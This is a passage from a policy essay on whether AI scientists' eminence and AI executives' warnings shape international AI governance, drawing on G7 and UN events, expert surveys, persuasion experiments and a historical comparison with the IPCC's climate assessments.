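The leaders responded warmly. Macron said the G7 would create a platform for democracies to define standards, and planned a ministerial meeting for September. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, a body he used to chair that coordinates financial regulators. Trump, whose science adviser had dismissed existential risk in front of Bengio nine months earlier, said afterwards, "We have to be very careful with it."

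But the executives' arguments may not explain the difference, because American policy had begun to change before the lunch. On 2 June Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary system for companies to give the government early access to their most powerful models. On 12 June his administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, which led the company to withdraw them from all its customers. Kirton also attributes much of the leaders' concern to Anthropic's Mythos model, which had shown how vulnerable their computer systems were.

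The other governments had an urgent reason to be polite to the executives, because they had just learned that they could lose access to American AI overnight. The National reported on the day of the lunch that French officials were already promoting a plan for "trusted partners" to share advanced models. France also invited a company head from every G7 member and from India. Bitter interprets these invitations as a sign that governments wanted their own AI industries. That reason for inviting executives has little to do with what they know about risk.

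Much of the evidence that Altman persuaded anyone also comes from OpenAI. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that countries and companies were "coalescing" around the forum. Politico reported that Arthur Mensch of Mistral, who was in the same room, warned that American companies could entrench themselves abroad by "owning the standards". The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reported that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

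The September 2026 Security Council briefing allows a fairer comparison, because Bengio, Altman and Amodei spoke to the same governments on the same day. The company heads did no better than the professor at changing the American position. At Évian they had asked for something Washington could lead, which was easier to accept.

### Whose interests do company warnings serve?

Critics say executives warn about AI because the warnings help them. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes part of this case in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). He calls the G7 proposal "obviously self-serving", since one set of rules would spare companies the expense of complying with many. He argues that purely technical standards would let companies appear accountable without changing how they treat customers and competitors.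 Brookings published this criticism even though, as it discloses, Google and Meta are among its donors.

Warnings may help companies in other ways. They can make a product seem powerful, and two of the three largest developers were preparing to go public when their heads went to Évian, according to The Next Web's *Altman, Amodei, and Hassabis are heading to the G7*. Warnings can also shift attention from present conduct to future models. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues argue that the 2023 summits focused on unexpected capabilities and testing, when the deeper question was who controls the technology and decides how to use it.

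The usual reply is that a company would be foolish to invent a danger in its own product. Warnings can frighten customers and investors, and they invite regulation. The American order of June 2026 shows how much a government's alarm can harm a company. Anthropic lost the use of its best models everywhere and objected that the security concern did not justify the order.

This reply is strong against the claim that the warnings are only advertising, but weaker against Ng's point about competition, because a rule can hurt a company and hurt its competitors more. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $40 million, so the large company could sincerely dislike the law and still gain an advantage over the start-up.

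A government can learn more from what an executive asks for than from how alarming the executive's warnings are. A company that wants a single market would ask for common standards whether or not it believed in the danger, so that request is weak evidence of sincerity. Asking for enforceable limits on its own most profitable model, with outsiders deciding when it had crossed them, would be stronger evidence, because the company would be giving up something a cynical competitor would keep. By the same logic, Wheeler wants the G7 to accept the offer of standards, but to involve civil society in writing them and to make them enforceable. His model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and can blacklist countries that break them.

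Whether the executives are sincere or self-interested does not determine whether they are right. Bengio and Hinton give much the same warning without a commercial model to sell, so profit cannot fully explain it. But neither can confirm what a company reports about an unreleased model unless the company lets outsiders test it.

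## Surveys, experiments and citation data: does eminence persuade?

Bengio, Hinton and Altman differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of scientific fame by comparing them. Researchers can estimate it better by comparing thousands of papers or randomly choosing who receives which message. But nearly all such studies are about scientists or the general public, and diplomats may respond differently.

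### Whose papers international organisations cite

In *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025) linked 230,737 scientific papers to the documents of intergovernmental organisations that cited them between 2015 and 2023. These organisations, which include the UN and the World Bank, directly cited only 0.71 per cent of all papers published since 2015.

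The researchers sorted the cited papers into 23 fields and divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors. They then counted how many of the top-credited scientists in each field it took to account for 30 per cent of the cited work. In climate modelling it took 258 people, or 0.62 per cent of the scientists whose work the organisations had cited. In data science and AI it took 3.5 per cent. Most of the leading climate modellers also belonged to one close network of co-authors, while AI had no such core.

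International organisations therefore drew on a broader group of authors in AI than in climate modelling, although the Security Council has heard from only a few AI scientists. Both can be true because an official writing about AI in hospitals needs a relevant paper, while a government choosing speakers may want a well-known name. The data also end in 2023, before Bengio's first report.

Influential climate scientists might be cited more often because they study what policymakers need to know. To test this, Asatani and colleagues paired these scientists' papers with similar ones by other people. Software converted each paper's abstract into numbers representing its meaning, then searched 20 million papers for close matches. The papers in each pair appeared within a year of each other and shared no authors, and only one had an author from the influential group. Across the 2,450 pairs, organisations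 had cited 50.1 per cent of the influential scientists' papers and 28.1 per cent of the others.

This does not prove that fame caused the difference, partly because the researchers used policy citations to decide who was influential. Suppose 1,000 equally good and equally obscure scientists each write ten papers, and every paper has a 28 per cent chance of a policy citation. By luck alone, about seven of them will have at least seven cited papers. If those seven were labelled "influential", the data would show that organisations cited their work far more often than other people's. The real group had at least 20 papers each on average, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the definition of "influential" exaggerates the gap.

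Two papers with similar abstracts can differ in quality, data and journal. Also, 97 of the 258 scientists had written for the IPCC, one of the organisations whose citations the researchers counted, so some could have cited themselves or their colleagues.

The same study has another result that is less circular. A paper had more than a 10 per cent chance of a policy citation if any of its authors already had eight or more policy-cited papers. The definition cannot have produced this pattern because the earlier citations came first, though such authors may just have kept working on useful subjects. Either way, the advantage belongs to people whom international organisations already know. Bengio became known to them in this way by chairing the International AI Safety Report, and winning a Nobel Prize does not automatically have the same effect.

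### How far AI researchers agree

When a politician cites "the experts" on extinction risk, it matters how many experts agree. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in a journal as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed only 111 people but asked why they held their views.

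Two newer studies used panels of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a panel that makes regular predictions about AI.

| Survey | Question | Result |
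|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5 per cent, mean 16.2 per cent |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | The one thing that most worries you about AI | 3 per cent named existential risk |
| Field, published 2025 | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77 per cent agreed |
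| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Chance of catastrophic harm within five years from each of 24 risks | Above 10 per cent for 18 of them |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May to June 2026 | Chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10 per cent of people within five years | Median 2 per cent if AI progress is slow, 10 per cent if it is rapid |

These results seem to conflict mainly because the questions differ. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because misinformation is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control", named by another 4 per cent, separately from existential risk.

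In the 2023 survey, the mean estimate was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that 37.8 to 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is therefore higher than the typical researcher's but not eccentric. LeCun has put the chance below 1 per cent. A minister who heard only one of them would get a poor idea of how much researchers' estimates vary.

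Some researchers think the questions biased the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part, objecting that many were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replied in a methodological FAQ that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the survey was. Asking directly about extinction may well make people take it more seriously, but an open question about their main worry will miss dangers they consider both grave and unlikely.

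Low response rates weaken all three surveys of researchers. About one in seven of those invited answered the 2023 survey, and one in ten answered Field's. The 2024 survey received 4,260 responses from nearly 100,000 invitations. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, and nobody knows which side this would have favoured.

Saeri and colleagues counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. A very bad cyberattack might cross the financial threshold without killing anyone, so a politician should not quote the study's figures as estimates of extinction risk.

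#### Why they disagree

Field found that respondents tended to see future AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they cannot, but the division was not clean. While 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 per cent thought people generally overstated those risks. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so roughly a fifth of respondents or more must have agreed with both statements. A diplomat could accurately quote either figure alone, but the two would give opposite impressions of what respondents thought.

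Many of the AI experts knew little about safety research. 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard the name. The term covers the idea behind Russell's coffee robot, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. LeCun, for example, knows these ideas well and is still unconvinced. The cause may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

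Expectations about the speed of progress seem to matter more. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought an AI catastrophe this century was five times as likely if AI could match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 as if it was still only a capable assistant then. Bengio's team had also attributed much of the dispute about risk to different expectations about the speed of progress. Evidence about how fast AI is improving may therefore be more useful to governments than another eminent person's estimate of the danger.

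### What officials believe

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

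The second survey took place in May and June 2023, just as Hinton left Google and the extinction statement came out. But ChatGPT had also appeared since the first survey, and the researchers did not ask respondents whether a scientist had changed their minds, so the survey can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT.

The finding most relevant to diplomacy is that 52 per cent of the officials did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. Haas argued that this kind of uncertainty leads governments to turn to experts. However, a county official who feels uninformed can leave AI to someone else, and 57 per cent of those surveyed thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about it in the next few years. A foreign ministry has less choice once AI is on the Security Council's agenda.

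### Experiments with warnings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how warnings about AI affect the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

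Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In one experiment, people who read these headlines expected immediate harms to have a somewhat smaller impact, but the researchers did not find this effect when they repeated the test. All the groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

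This is good evidence against the claim that warnings about extinction make individuals forget present harms. It is much weaker evidence about governments, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because the experiments did not cover institutional agendas, funding or regulators' attention. A person can worry about both at once, but a summit lasts only a couple of days, so time spent on one leaves less for the other.

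Hoes and Gilardi varied the content of the warnings but not the eminence of the people giving them. Field came a little closer to testing eminence by randomly assigning AI experts to read one of four texts. Among them were an excerpt from Stuart Russell, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary magazine article that served as a baseline. Readers rated Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the texts changed their beliefs by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, so the test was too small to detect a modest effect. Russell's text also differed from the others in both argument and author, so even a clear result would not have shown which of the two had persuaded people.

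#### A talk at Harvard

Newcomers may be easier to persuade than experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

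Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it.

The study had no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and an author. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and may have felt some pressure to agree with it. Even so, the pattern is plausible, and many ministers are more like the newcomers than the experts. Soares has no Turing Award or Nobel Prize, so a speaker can apparently change an audience's views without one, at least briefly.

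#### From concern to action

People who accept a warning may still not act on it. In a July 2023 poll cited by Kestin and Soares, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the extinction statement. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that this kind of message mobilises few, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate an AI takeover to their own lives.

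They also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who saw four at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. The researchers work for communications and advocacy organisations, but the result is more credible because it goes against the instincts of many people who share their concern about extinction. The test did not measure how many people would sign a petition or call a politician.

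A weak public response does not necessarily make scientists less influential in diplomacy. Trippenbach and colleagues note that elites and institutions largely decide policy on subjects the public considers unimportant. A minister may then listen more to scientists, but also more to companies.

### How negotiators responded to climate forecasts

No published experiment appears to test whether a scientist's eminence changes what diplomats or ministers believe or do about AI. The nearest equivalent is *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, for which Bosetti, Weber and colleagues recruited 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference. More than half were active negotiators, including eight heads of delegation.

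The policymakers first gave their own probabilities for how much the world would warm by 2100. They then saw the main climate models' forecasts for a particular path of emissions, in one of three randomly assigned formats, and gave new probabilities for that path. About 19 per cent adopted the forecasts almost exactly, 61 per cent moved towards them and 18 per cent did not move. On average, their new answers stayed closer to their earlier estimates than to the forecasts. A comparison group of 140 business students followed the forecasts more closely, and negotiators followed them less closely than the other policymakers at the conference.

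Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may have been reluctant to depart from their country's position, even in a research exercise. Some may also have doubted that the world would follow the emissions path in the question. Showing each model's estimate, instead of only the average and range, brought policymakers closer to the forecasts. It made no significant difference to the students, so results from the public may not apply to diplomats.

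The experiment varied the format of the evidence, not the fame of the scientist. But it suggests that negotiators are cautious even about a summary of a whole field's models. They would probably be at least as cautious about one person's warning on AI, where there are no comparable models and equally eminent scientists disagree.

### An experiment for AI diplomats

Researchers could run a similar experiment at the next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The main difficulty is changing the scientist's name without changing the argument or lying to participants. The 2023 paper *Managing AI Risks* would allow this, because Hinton and Bengio wrote it with much less famous colleagues, and it can be truthfully attributed to any of them. All participants could read the same passage, with half shown Hinton's name and prizes and the other half shown the name and post of a little-known co-author.

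The researchers could also give half of each group a short reply by LeCun and the other half a neutral text of the same length. This would show whether a famous opponent cancels any advantage of Hinton's name.

Participants would then say whether they wanted the author to brief their ministry, which measures access. They would also choose one of two draft clauses on AI model testing to recommend to their government, which comes closer to measuring influence. Asking for their view of the clauses a few weeks beforehand would show who had changed position.

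The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 50 per cent of those who read the unknown author recommend the stronger clause, and 65 per cent of those who read Hinton do. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about this many people:

*7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 166*

That is 332 people, fewer than two per UN member state but about 50% more than took part in Paris. Testing whether LeCun's reply changes the effect of Hinton's name would take about four times as many people, so researchers would probably have to repeat the experiment at several meetings.

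If Hinton's name led to more invitations but had no effect on the choice of clause, his eminence would have brought him access but not influence. But many diplomats in New York act on instructions, so the sample should also include the officials in national capitals who write them. Because a questionnaire answer does not commit a government, the researchers should also check months later whether those instructions have changed.

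## Historical comparison: climate scientists and the IPCC

Scientists have advised governments on climate change for decades, so the record can show what becomes of such advice over time. An experiment could not show this, although it could show whether Hinton's name makes a diplomat prefer one clause to another. Governments and scientists also had the climate example in mind when they designed the new AI bodies.

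### From Villach to the IPCC

In October 1985 scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and an international council of scientific unions hosted the meeting. The scientists came as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They had recently learned that methane and other gases could together warm the planet about as much as carbon dioxide, so changes they had expected in a century might come in half that time. They agreed that within decades there could be a temperature rise greater than "any in man's history", and they suggested that governments consider a treaty.

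The press took no notice, according to a history from the American Institute of Physics. But UNEP's director, the Egyptian biologist Mostafa Tolba, had just steered governments to an agreement on the ozone layer. He wanted another on climate and wrote to the US secretary of state, George Shultz, urging action. A UNEP planning document of the same year also called for a climate treaty, so the scientists may have strengthened a plan Tolba already had.

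In July 1986 the three hosts set up a six-member Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, with each host choosing two members. The group did not have to report to any government. According to *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997), one member, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, later said it had "no money and no muscle". A private foundation paid for workshops in 1987, where participants proposed limiting global warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala objects that deciding how much warming is tolerable was a value judgment, which scientists had no special qualification to make.

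Meanwhile, Tolba's letter had divided the US government. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty, but the White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies. The Department of Energy, which had its own climate assessment, complained that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The agencies compromised on an assessment run by governments. Supporters of a treaty hoped the assessment would win over other countries, and opponents gained time. The American Institute of Physics adds that conservatives in the Reagan administration feared what independent scientists would say if governments did not control the process.

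The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) executive council agreed in June 1987 to create the body that became the IPCC, and in March 1988 the WMO asked governments whether they wanted to join. On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a US Senate committee that he was 99 per cent certain the recent warming was not a natural variation. It was an exceptionally hot summer, and his testimony made headlines. Days later, experts at a conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. The IPCC held its first session that November.

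Documents from 1987 and March 1988 rule out Hansen's testimony and the Toronto conference as causes of the decision to create the IPCC, although both events probably made governments pay more attention to the new body. Both took place in the last few months before the panel was formed, and one participant in the conference wrote that it had given impetus to the panel's formation. Most claims about AI scientists and the summits still lack dated evidence like the 1987 and 1988 documents.

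The Villach scientists have a better claim to influence, since their meeting led to Tolba's letter, which in turn led to the American proposal. But they had asked for a small task force and perhaps a treaty, and got a large body under government control instead, partly because some American officials wanted to slow things down.

### Bolin and line-by-line approval

Governments chose Bolin as the IPCC's first chair. He had taken part in almost every international climate assessment since 1970. Agrawala, who worked for the IPCC in 1994 and 1995, thinks an official or a less eminent scientist might have failed in the job. Bolin's reputation probably drew in other leading scientists, who made the panel more attractive to their colleagues and better able to resist political pressure. If so, his standing mainly helped the panel recruit scientists, and helped persuade ministers only indirectly.

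Bolin also thought eminence was not enough. He told a colleague that many developing countries "simply do not trust assessments" in which their own people had taken no part. The number of countries attending from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, rose from 14 at the first IPCC session to 98 at a session in 1995.

IPCC scientists write long reports and a short summary of each for policymakers. Since 1993 the panel's rules have required governments to approve each summary line by line, by consensus, but governments do not negotiate the wording of the long reports. In the summaries, small island states tend to want stronger warnings, while oil producers want more emphasis on uncertainty. Developing countries prefer to stress past emissions, which came mostly from rich countries, and rich countries prefer to stress future ones.

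At a meeting in Madrid in 1995, delegates spent a day and a half on the final sentences of one summary. After midnight, when the interpreters had gone, Bolin suggested the word "discernible" to describe the human influence on the climate. The delegates applauded, and the chair brought down the gavel before Saudi Arabia could object. Finding a word that the scientists could defend and the governments could accept took a skill that a famous scientist does not need to sign an open letter.

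Governments can also catch problems that scientists have missed. In July 1995 they refused to approve a report in which economists had valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in poor ones. The figures implied that climate deaths in poor countries mattered less, though they looked like a technical assumption. A panel that publishes without government approval has to find such problems itself.

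The need for consensus can also keep serious risks out of a report's conclusions. In 2007 the IPCC omitted the possibility of ice sheets sliding rapidly into the oceans from its conclusions on sea level, because scientists could not agree on how likely it was. The American Institute of Physics argues that this was not really cautious, since people who buy fire insurance focus on the worst outcomes. Ressa made a similar point when she called the UN Scientific Panel's report the floor of its members' concern.

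### The removal of Robert Watson

Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who had worked in the Clinton administration, succeeded Bolin and openly favoured cutting emissions. In February 2001, weeks after George W. Bush took office, ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo, "Can Watson be replaced now, at the request of the U.S.?" An environmental group obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act, according to CBS News' *U.S. Scientist Booted Off Climate Panel*.

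The United States declined to nominate Watson for a second term and backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist. On 19 April 2002 governments elected Pachauri by 76 votes to Watson's 49, and a Brazilian candidate received seven. Most industrialised countries supported Watson, and most developing countries supported Pachauri.

The head of the American delegation said that his government was for Pachauri, not against Watson, and that it was time to give developing countries a chance. But an American official had told reporters before the vote that "the administration is unhappy with Watson", according to Dawn. Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002) reports further reasons given by delegates: the choice helped relations with India, and an IPCC without an American chair would carry less weight in Washington.

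The new administration had its own reasons to want a Clinton appointee gone, so the memo does not prove that ExxonMobil caused the change. The United States also could not have removed Watson by itself. Another 75 governments voted the same way, and many of them had good reason to want the IPCC to have its first chair from a developing country.

Replacing Watson with Pachauri as chair did not change the evidence or the hundreds of people who assessed it. If the aim was to make the IPCC milder, the change failed. Pachauri became as worried as the scientists he led, and the 2007 report was more alarming than the one produced under Watson.

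Bengio is harder to remove than Watson was, because governments don't vote on either of his chairs. But governments do appoint the UN Scientific Panel's members, and the first terms end in 2029.

### What the reports changed

The IPCC has a stronger claim to influence than any AI body so far. After its first report in 1990, the General Assembly opened treaty negotiations, and more than 150 states signed the UN climate convention in 1992. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the talks, told Agrawala that they would "definitely not" have succeeded without the IPCC. He credited the panel with educating officials who then became willing to negotiate. Ripert knew the negotiations closely, but he was not neutral, since he had also chaired an IPCC committee.

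Tim Wirth, the chief American negotiator, used the sentence about a "discernible" human influence to argue that governments should stop debating the science and commit to a binding treaty. In 1997 they agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on rich countries' emissions.

Scientists' influence on how governments report emissions is less famous but easier to trace. The climate convention required comparable methods, and the IPCC and the OECD supplied them in a manual. Rich countries adopted these methods, as anyone can check by comparing their national reports with the manual.

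The IPCC did not bring global emissions down. The Toronto target was to cut them to a fifth below their 1988 level by 2005, but by then they were more than a third above it. The US Congress would not act on the Kyoto Protocol, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Emissions might have risen even faster without the IPCC, but nobody can measure by how much. In terms of the kinds of influence described earlier, climate scientists changed the agenda, the wording of official texts and the institutions, but had much less effect on conduct where changing it was expensive.

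### Three designs compared

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summaries | The chair, after governments' nominees comment | The 40 members |
| Length of cycle | Six to seven years, with special reports in between | About a year, with shorter updates | One year, with thematic briefs |
| Who sets the procedure | A plenary of all member states | The British government, in 2024 | The panel itself |
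| Conflicts of interest | Published policy and declarations before work starts | Openness about contributors' interests, and a mark on company sources | Disclosure to the UN, without published declarations |
| Recommendations | None, but one working group assesses policy options | None | None, according to the co-chairs |

The IPCC's long reporting cycle gives reviewers time. For one part of the 1995 report, 700 experts from 58 countries commented on drafts before governments saw them. The UN Scientific Panel, by contrast, wrote its first report in about six weeks. The Council on Foreign Relations says the panel's thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

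The IPCC's slow work has also frustrated its users. In 1994 the chair of the climate negotiations complained that the IPCC had helped to create the treaty but then could not supply the evidence the treaty needed on time. The IPCC responded with technical papers that took about six months to produce. The papers used only material that governments had already accepted, so that they would not need another round of line-by-line approval. The UN Scientific Panel could do the same with its briefs once it has a full report to draw on.

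The IPCC also lacked good rules at first. It had no formal procedure for peer review until 1993 and no conflict-of-interest policy until 2011, when it adopted one after an outside review. Critics of the UN Scientific Panel want it to put such rules in place within a year or two, although the IPCC took more than twenty years. This is reasonable because the panel can copy the IPCC's rules instead of developing its own from scratch.

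States could have chosen a compromise between the IPCC's model and full independence. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a council of 40 states that could change the scientists' text by a two-thirds vote. Any state that lost the vote could add a dissenting footnote. A single government could not have blocked a finding, as it can at the IPCC, but 27 together could have rewritten it. The final design gives governments no such power.

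### Should the scientists recommend policies?

On 1 July 2026, when the AI panel presented its first report, an AFP reporter challenged its refusal to recommend anything. She said that the IPCC had spent its early years explaining the science "and it didn't work", and that many of its experts had since joined the fight against climate change. She asked whether the panel should at least warn governments where a particular course might lead.

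According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio replied that facts and preferences are different, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. People who had seen it had advised the panel to keep a "clean separation" between science and policy. He said that the Global Dialogue existed to discuss policy, and that scientists could still campaign as individuals, as he and Ressa did.

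The reporter was right that describing a danger does not make governments act on it, but recommendations had not worked either. The Toronto experts gave governments a precise target in 1988, and governments missed it. Two years later, IPCC scientists described the problem without setting a target, and treaty talks followed. This comparison favours Bengio, but it is imperfect because governments had taken part in the IPCC's work and approved its summaries, and one IPCC group had discussed what a treaty might contain.

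That group shows that the early IPCC separated science from policy less strictly than Bengio wants to. Ripert thought its work saved the negotiators time. The separation came in 1990, when Brazil, Mexico and others moved the treaty talks to the General Assembly. They distrusted a process in which developing countries had such a small part and saw climate as a development issue as well as a scientific one.

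Bengio's example also supports a different conclusion from the one he drew. Governments fight over the IPCC's summaries because they have to approve them, even though the IPCC makes no recommendations. The UN Scientific Panel avoids those fights because it publishes without government approval, and it could still avoid them if it recommended policies. Governments might then retaliate by, for example, withholding money or rejecting nominees.

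Watson's case is better evidence for Bengio's caution, because a government withdrew its support from a chair who advocated a policy. But Watson lost his post for expressing his own views, not for recommendations in an IPCC report. Limiting what a panel may publish does not protect a chair who campaigns in a personal capacity. Bengio himself asked the Security Council to support licensing of advanced AI less than three months after defending the separation.

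The panel could also estimate what licensing, incident reporting or independent testing would cost and how much harm each might prevent, and leave the choice to ministers. The IPCC's third working group does this for ways of cutting emissions, and Pielke would call it honest brokering. Ressa said at the same briefing that the panel provides "the evidence and the options", so she may already see this as part of its job.

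### Where the comparison fails

Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air since the late 1950s, and any government with the right instruments can check their results. Oil companies could dispute the findings but could not stop others from taking measurements. AI developers, by contrast, control much of the evidence about their systems, and Ressa told reporters that access for independent evaluators was the first thing that would improve that evidence. An AI panel with the IPCC's rules and budget would still lack this access unless governments required it or companies agreed to it.

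The worst risks from AI also have no observed record. In February 2026 Bengio compared them to climate tipping points, sudden shifts that scientists have too little past evidence to be sure about. He said people had no experience of machines that might be smarter than they are (Digital Watch, *Why science metters in global AI governance*, 2026). Climate scientists could not run controlled experiments on the planet, but they understood the physics and could check their predictions against ice cores and rising temperatures. In 1990 the IPCC predicted that it would take another decade to be confident that greenhouse gases were behind the warming, and the evidence came at roughly that time. Nobody can predict when evidence will settle whether people would keep control of a system more capable than themselves.

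The IPCC's consensus rule worked best for the central estimate of warming and worst for unlikely disasters, which are what Bengio and Hinton most want governments to consider. A panel on AI would do better to publish the range of its members' estimates, with their reasons, than to publish only what they all accept.

Bengio also said in February that AI scientists agree with each other less than climate scientists do. That is true today, but the fairer comparison is with climate science around 1990. Surveys in the early 1990s found that most climate experts thought their understanding was poor, and about one in ten was fairly confident that there would be no warming, but roughly two-thirds thought there was enough evidence to start taking precautions. Governments signed the climate convention while scientists were still this uncertain, so disagreement among AI researchers does not rule out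 an international agreement on AI. Climate scientists later converged because new measurements kept supporting the same conclusions, and AI researchers may not get similar evidence to resolve their deepest disagreements.

The difference in speed is easiest to put in numbers. At the seven-month doubling time that Bengio's team reported for the tasks AI agents can manage, a six-year IPCC cycle would bring growth by a factor of:

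*2^(72 ÷ 7) ≈ 1,250*

Agents would be managing tasks more than a thousand times as long by the time the next report came out. At the same rate, tasks become about 3.3 times as long in one year, so even an annual report describes systems well behind the current ones. Carbon dioxide in the air, by contrast, rises by less than 1 per cent a year, and a five-year-old climate report is still mostly right about the climate.

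### A consensus organised by researchers

One proposal would use the IPCC's method without involving governments. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that many people produce evidence about AI and that Bengio's team summarises it well, but that nobody helps researchers reach agreement. Bommasani, who had helped write the first full International AI Safety Report, wants NeurIPS to take on that role. NeurIPS is the leading AI research conference, and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

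He suggests starting with a permanent working group, a category for papers that try to resolve disagreements, and debates with audience surveys before and after. He would begin with technical questions that regulators already face, such as which tests of a model's abilities are valid and whether the amount of computing used to train a model is a good way to decide which models a law should cover.

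Bommasani responds to the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by saying that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before years of work brought them together. He adds that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure the present. This argument is persuasive for tests and thresholds, and agreement on those would bring AI researchers closer to the shared standards of evidence that Haas looked for. It is less persuasive for extinction risk, because better tests of current models would leave much of the dispute unresolved.

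The conference also depends heavily on money from AI companies, and many of those companies' employees attend. Bommasani thinks it could manage these conflicts of interest with rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. But a reviewer with a conflict can step aside from one paper, whereas the whole industry has an interest in which models a law covers.

The climate scientists at Villach reached a consensus without government officials, and the US Department of Energy dismissed it for that reason. A government that disliked a NeurIPS consensus could do the same. The conference might have more success supplying the official bodies with agreed tests to cite, much as governments adopted the IPCC's methods for counting emissions.
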